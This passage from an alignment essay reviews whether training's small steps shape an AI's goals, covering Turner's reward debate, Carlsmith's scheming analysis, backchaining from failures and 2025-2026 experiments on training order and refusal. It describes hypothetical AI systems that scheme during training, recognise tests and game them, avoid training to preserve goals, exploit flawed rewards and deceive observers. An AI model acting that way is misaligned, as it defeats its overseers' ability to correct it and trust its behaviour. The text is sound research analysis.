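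Ruthenis's own proposal has the model learn about the world first. Developers would train a predictive model, use a tool that doesn't yet exist to strip out its rules of thumb, and then train it to obey commands. Erik Jenner objected in the comments that a model which understands people can represent both a command's literal meaning and what the person meant by it. The reward would still have to favour what the person meant.

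Another commenter, Jobst Heitzig, suggested changing the optimiser so that it stays closer to its starting point. If x₀ is the starting point and x the current one, each step would take the direction d that minimises

d · (x − x₀)

among all directions within a fixed angle of steepest descent. Heitzig called this "stochastic cone descent". Ruthenis answered that it was a change on the scale of momentum and wouldn't reliably remove the greed. Heitzig disputed the comparison, because momentum takes no account of the distance from the start. But if the angle is less than 90 degrees, every sufficiently small step still has to reduce the loss. The method might choose a different proxy, but couldn't cross a stretch where building a better world model brings no immediate gain. Ruthenis concluded that the only real way to take the shortest path is for people to design the system by hand.

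### Would training reach a system that pursues reward?

If early rules can become lasting goals, a system trained with reward may never come to care about reward. In many kinds of reinforcement learning, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and steer the robot towards it. On this basis, Alex Turner concluded in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

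In the comments, Turner imagined an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching raspberries and has learned to seek them. A maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent enters the maze with probability p and always finds the blueberry there, its average reward is

R = 100p + 1(1 − p)

A policy gradient changes the log-odds of entering, and the slope of R with respect to those log-odds is 99p(1 − p). This is about 25 when p is one half, 0.1 when p is one in a thousand, and 0.0001 when p is one in a million. An agent that never enters gets no gradient towards entering. If it understood its training, it might stay out deliberately, because the blueberry would change its goals and make it collect fewer raspberries.

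Another commenter thought this combination of abilities was bizarre. They argued that an agent able to predict how the blueberry would change its goals could also predict the reward, and that a sensible planner would seek it. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, would do so. A defender of Turner replied that a planner chooses by its learned estimate of value, which need not match the true reward.

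Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that gradient descent won't find the best possible policy, but doubted that it would miss the reward-seeking one. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score higher if it chooses actions it expects to earn reward than if it tries to complete the task. These aims lead to different actions even in ordinary training, because people sometimes reward work that only looks good, so training can favour the reward-seeking policy without the system exploring anywhere unusual. Christiano thought that if one model has a lower loss than another, that is strong evidence that gradient descent will find it instead, though the shape of the loss landscape might complicate this. GPT-3, for example, came to represent the meanings of words, although someone could have argued that a network that tracked only statistical associations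 had no way to start doing so.

Turner replied that supervised learning, which trained GPT-3, supplies exact gradients towards the desired output, while reinforcement learning depends on what the agent does. An agent that learns to turn right when there is an exit on the right, but not when there is a wall, has to distinguish exits from walls, but it doesn't have to represent the memory location that stores its reward. Turner also argued that selecting for something doesn't generally produce a system that pursues it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who maximise it. Christiano considered the human case weak evidence, because brains do much more than reinforcement learning, and people do want thriving grandchildren.

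Steven Byrnes took a position between the two. If early rewards closely track task completion, an agent could come to value the task, the reward or both. If it mainly values the task and becomes capable enough to influence its own training, it may avoid experiences that would change what it values, as a person might avoid an addictive drug. Byrnes would therefore have weakened Turner's claim that agents "won't" pursue reward to say that they "won't necessarily" do so.

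Byrnes's version seems the most defensible. A language model has been trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning starts. Its reasoning may occasionally include how a grader will judge its answer, and training can strengthen that habit whenever it increases reward. This doesn't establish that reward will become the model's main goal.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* disagrees with Turner and argues that any greedy optimiser pushes an agent towards pursuing the training objective at the expense of everything else, though by a complicated route that depends on what came before. Developers also push agents towards the objective, as the title of *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* suggests. If an agent settles for raspberries, its developers can change the exploration method or start again, and neither has to be a small step in the agent's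 parameters.

### Small steps towards scheming

An AI system might also pursue reward only as a means to something else. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or other AI systems. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed system that understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than humans.

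Training could produce a schemer in two ways. A system could develop a long-term goal because it happens to go along with good performance, and that goal could then motivate scheming once the system understands how training works. Alternatively, training could turn a non-schemer into a schemer because scheming raises its score, though the small steps of gradient descent might make this second route harder.

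Carlsmith discusses an example from Hubinger, in which a system that wants gold coins during the current episode (the period over which training rewards it) comes to want gold coins for all time. Suppose an episode lasts an hour, and scheming pays off only for a system that cares about what happens a year from now. Extending the system's concern from one hour to two gives it no reason to scheme. The change may even lower its score, because it now spends effort on coins that earn no reward. The problem is then similar to the ridge between the two valleys, because a system that schemes would score better, but the first small steps towards it don't improve the score.

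Carlsmith considers a person who mostly wants to spend time with family soon, and doubts that any tiny change to the connections in this person's brain would make them devoted to the far future. Such a change would be easier in a mind that stored its goal separately from a general ability to achieve whatever goal it had. If the mind were instead a mix of habits and impulses, training would have to change much more than the goal.

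Even so, Carlsmith doesn't rely on this obstacle. People once thought eyes couldn't evolve by small improvements, and a space with billions of dimensions may contain routes nobody can picture. The path could also be easier in a mixed system. If one weak long-term drive among many already motivates a little scheming, training could strengthen it gradually, with a small gain at each step.

If such routes exist, the goal that training produces may depend on which high-scoring goal is nearest to the system's current one. Many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, which makes it more likely that one of them is close. Carlsmith compares this to a neighbourhood with 100 Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. But training has already pushed the system towards goals that earn reward honestly. A system that wants round gold objects may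 need only a slight correction to want gold coins, and its habits already suit short episodes. Nobody has measured these distances in a real network, so we can't tell from this comparison which goal training would produce.

The order of training also gives developers an opportunity to discourage long-term goals. Before a system understands that it is in training, they can offer it a choice between fewer coins now and more coins later, and train it not to wait. Once a system understands this, a schemer might recognise the test and take the coins now to protect its long-term goal. Carlsmith warns that the opportunity may be brief, because a model that has learned to predict text already has most of the knowledge it needs to understand its situation.

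### Working back from a feared failure

adamShimi (2020), in *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment*, had already described a general method for asking this kind of question, and credited it to Hubinger. It starts with a feared behaviour and looks for a setting in which an ordinary local search would produce it.

Suppose developers train a system to make a man called Tom smile, and score it by whether a camera records him smiling. The system could put a photograph of a smiling Tom in front of the camera. adamShimi argues that this is probably a local optimum, since small changes, such as holding the photograph in the wrong place, would lower the score a lot. It also beats most other simple strategies, because making a real person smile reliably is hard. The method therefore suggests that this failure should be common, consistent with the many recorded cases of AI systems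 exploiting flawed scores.

The photograph trick being a local optimum explains why a search would stay there, but a full account must also explain how the search would reach it. The method is most useful when it makes people describe that route. Rohin Shah wrote that the method had exposed confusions in several concepts, including wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal.

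The failure might still be possible even if nobody can find a route to it, because people may have missed the route or the failure may require a different kind of learning algorithm. The method also only suits worries about a specific behaviour of a trained system, and it assumes that developers will keep using roughly the same kind of training.

Richard Ngo liked the method but thought it was incomplete. Ngo judged safety research by whether it could have made humans safe if somebody had used it while supervising human evolution. A technique can make sense for a simple local search but give no guidance about capable agents in a very complicated environment. For example, a penalty for having a large impact on the world is easy to describe for a simple task, but Ngo couldn't see how to apply it to the environment in which humans evolved, and so doubted that people would know how to apply it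 to advanced AI.

Shimi thought human evolution was too different from gradient descent to be a good test. Shimi and Ngo ended close to agreement, with Shimi's method suited to simple cases and Ngo's to what happens at scale.

### Does the order of training leave a mark?

Experiments on language models can test part of the claim that earlier training shapes what later training does. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of one partly trained model with about a billion parameters. They trained each copy on a further 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same training to follow instructions, which included refusing harmful requests.

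At this point the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. Lu and colleagues then trained every copy on the same examples to prefer the better of two answers. This lowered every copy's refusal rate, but by different amounts. The table gives the falls, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Copy that read web text last | Copy that read safety text last |
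|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

They found the same pattern when they used reinforcement learning to teach these two copies to find greatest common divisors. The copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the one that had read safety text lost far less of its tendency to refuse. A developer who tests only current behaviour could therefore miss that two models which behave the same can respond differently to the same gradient updates.

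When Lu and colleagues gave models both web text and safety text, the protection appeared only if the safety text came last, which doesn't support the idea that the earliest lessons last longest. The effect also faded almost to nothing when the final window was only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. For a model already trained on four trillion tokens, a 1% window would be 40 billion tokens. Refusing a request is a behaviour that could have many causes, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about goals.

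*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence about character. It varied the material about AI in models' pretraining data, then gave four versions the same later training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The later training included safety examples, but the models pretrained with positive material about AI remained more aligned than the baseline models, so later training did not completely overwrite the effects of pretraining.

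*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion and proposes building values into the training data from the first token, because it may be too late for deep alignment by the time developers normally start. The experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that timing matters, but they favour late over early exposure. To test Ruthenis's account, researchers would need to follow a proxy from its first appearance until it became a goal that guided planning. *Value Drifts* (2025) offers part of the method by measuring how far and when a model's expressed values change during later training, but those values may not be the goals that guide its actions.

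### If training were less local than assumed

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that enough training would always lead to whichever system the process most favours, whatever path it takes. This is partly because Chris Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD sometimes selects networks much as random guessing would. The mixed results on the volume hypothesis make this uncertain even for small networks, and Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter.

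If the starting point didn't limit where training ends up, Ruthenis's argument about inherited proxies would lose most of its force, and so would the idea that training never reaches reward-seeking policies because of where it started. Small steps would no longer protect a system from becoming a schemer, and developers would gain less from shaping goals early. Carlsmith describes how training might first produce a system that seeks reward in the current episode and then gradually turn it into a schemer, because so many goals can motivate scheming that some of them are very simple. Training might also do the reverse, because schemers plot with computation that honest systems can use for the task.

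Greedy training would not weaken arguments about systems that get the same training score. The score would give even a perfect search no basis for choosing the intended goal over a proxy that never failed in training, or an honest system over a schemer that performed equally well. Nor would greedy training affect the claim that sufficiently powerful work is dangerous however a system does it.

A better search would make flawed scores more dangerous. Charlie Steiner pointed out in reply to Ruthenis that developers can only collect examples of AI behaviour that human observers judge to be obedient, not examples of the obedience people would actually want. A system that learned these examples perfectly would learn to satisfy the observers, by deception if necessary. Some alignment proposals therefore rely on gradient descent stopping at a simpler, more human interpretation of the examples.

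Training that is less local could therefore reduce one danger and increase another. Carlsmith expects the disadvantage of having to plot to outweigh the advantage of simpler goals, and considers scheming more likely when the training path matters. On that view, a search whose result depended less on the path would be somewhat less likely to produce a schemer, but it would be better at finding the photograph of Tom.
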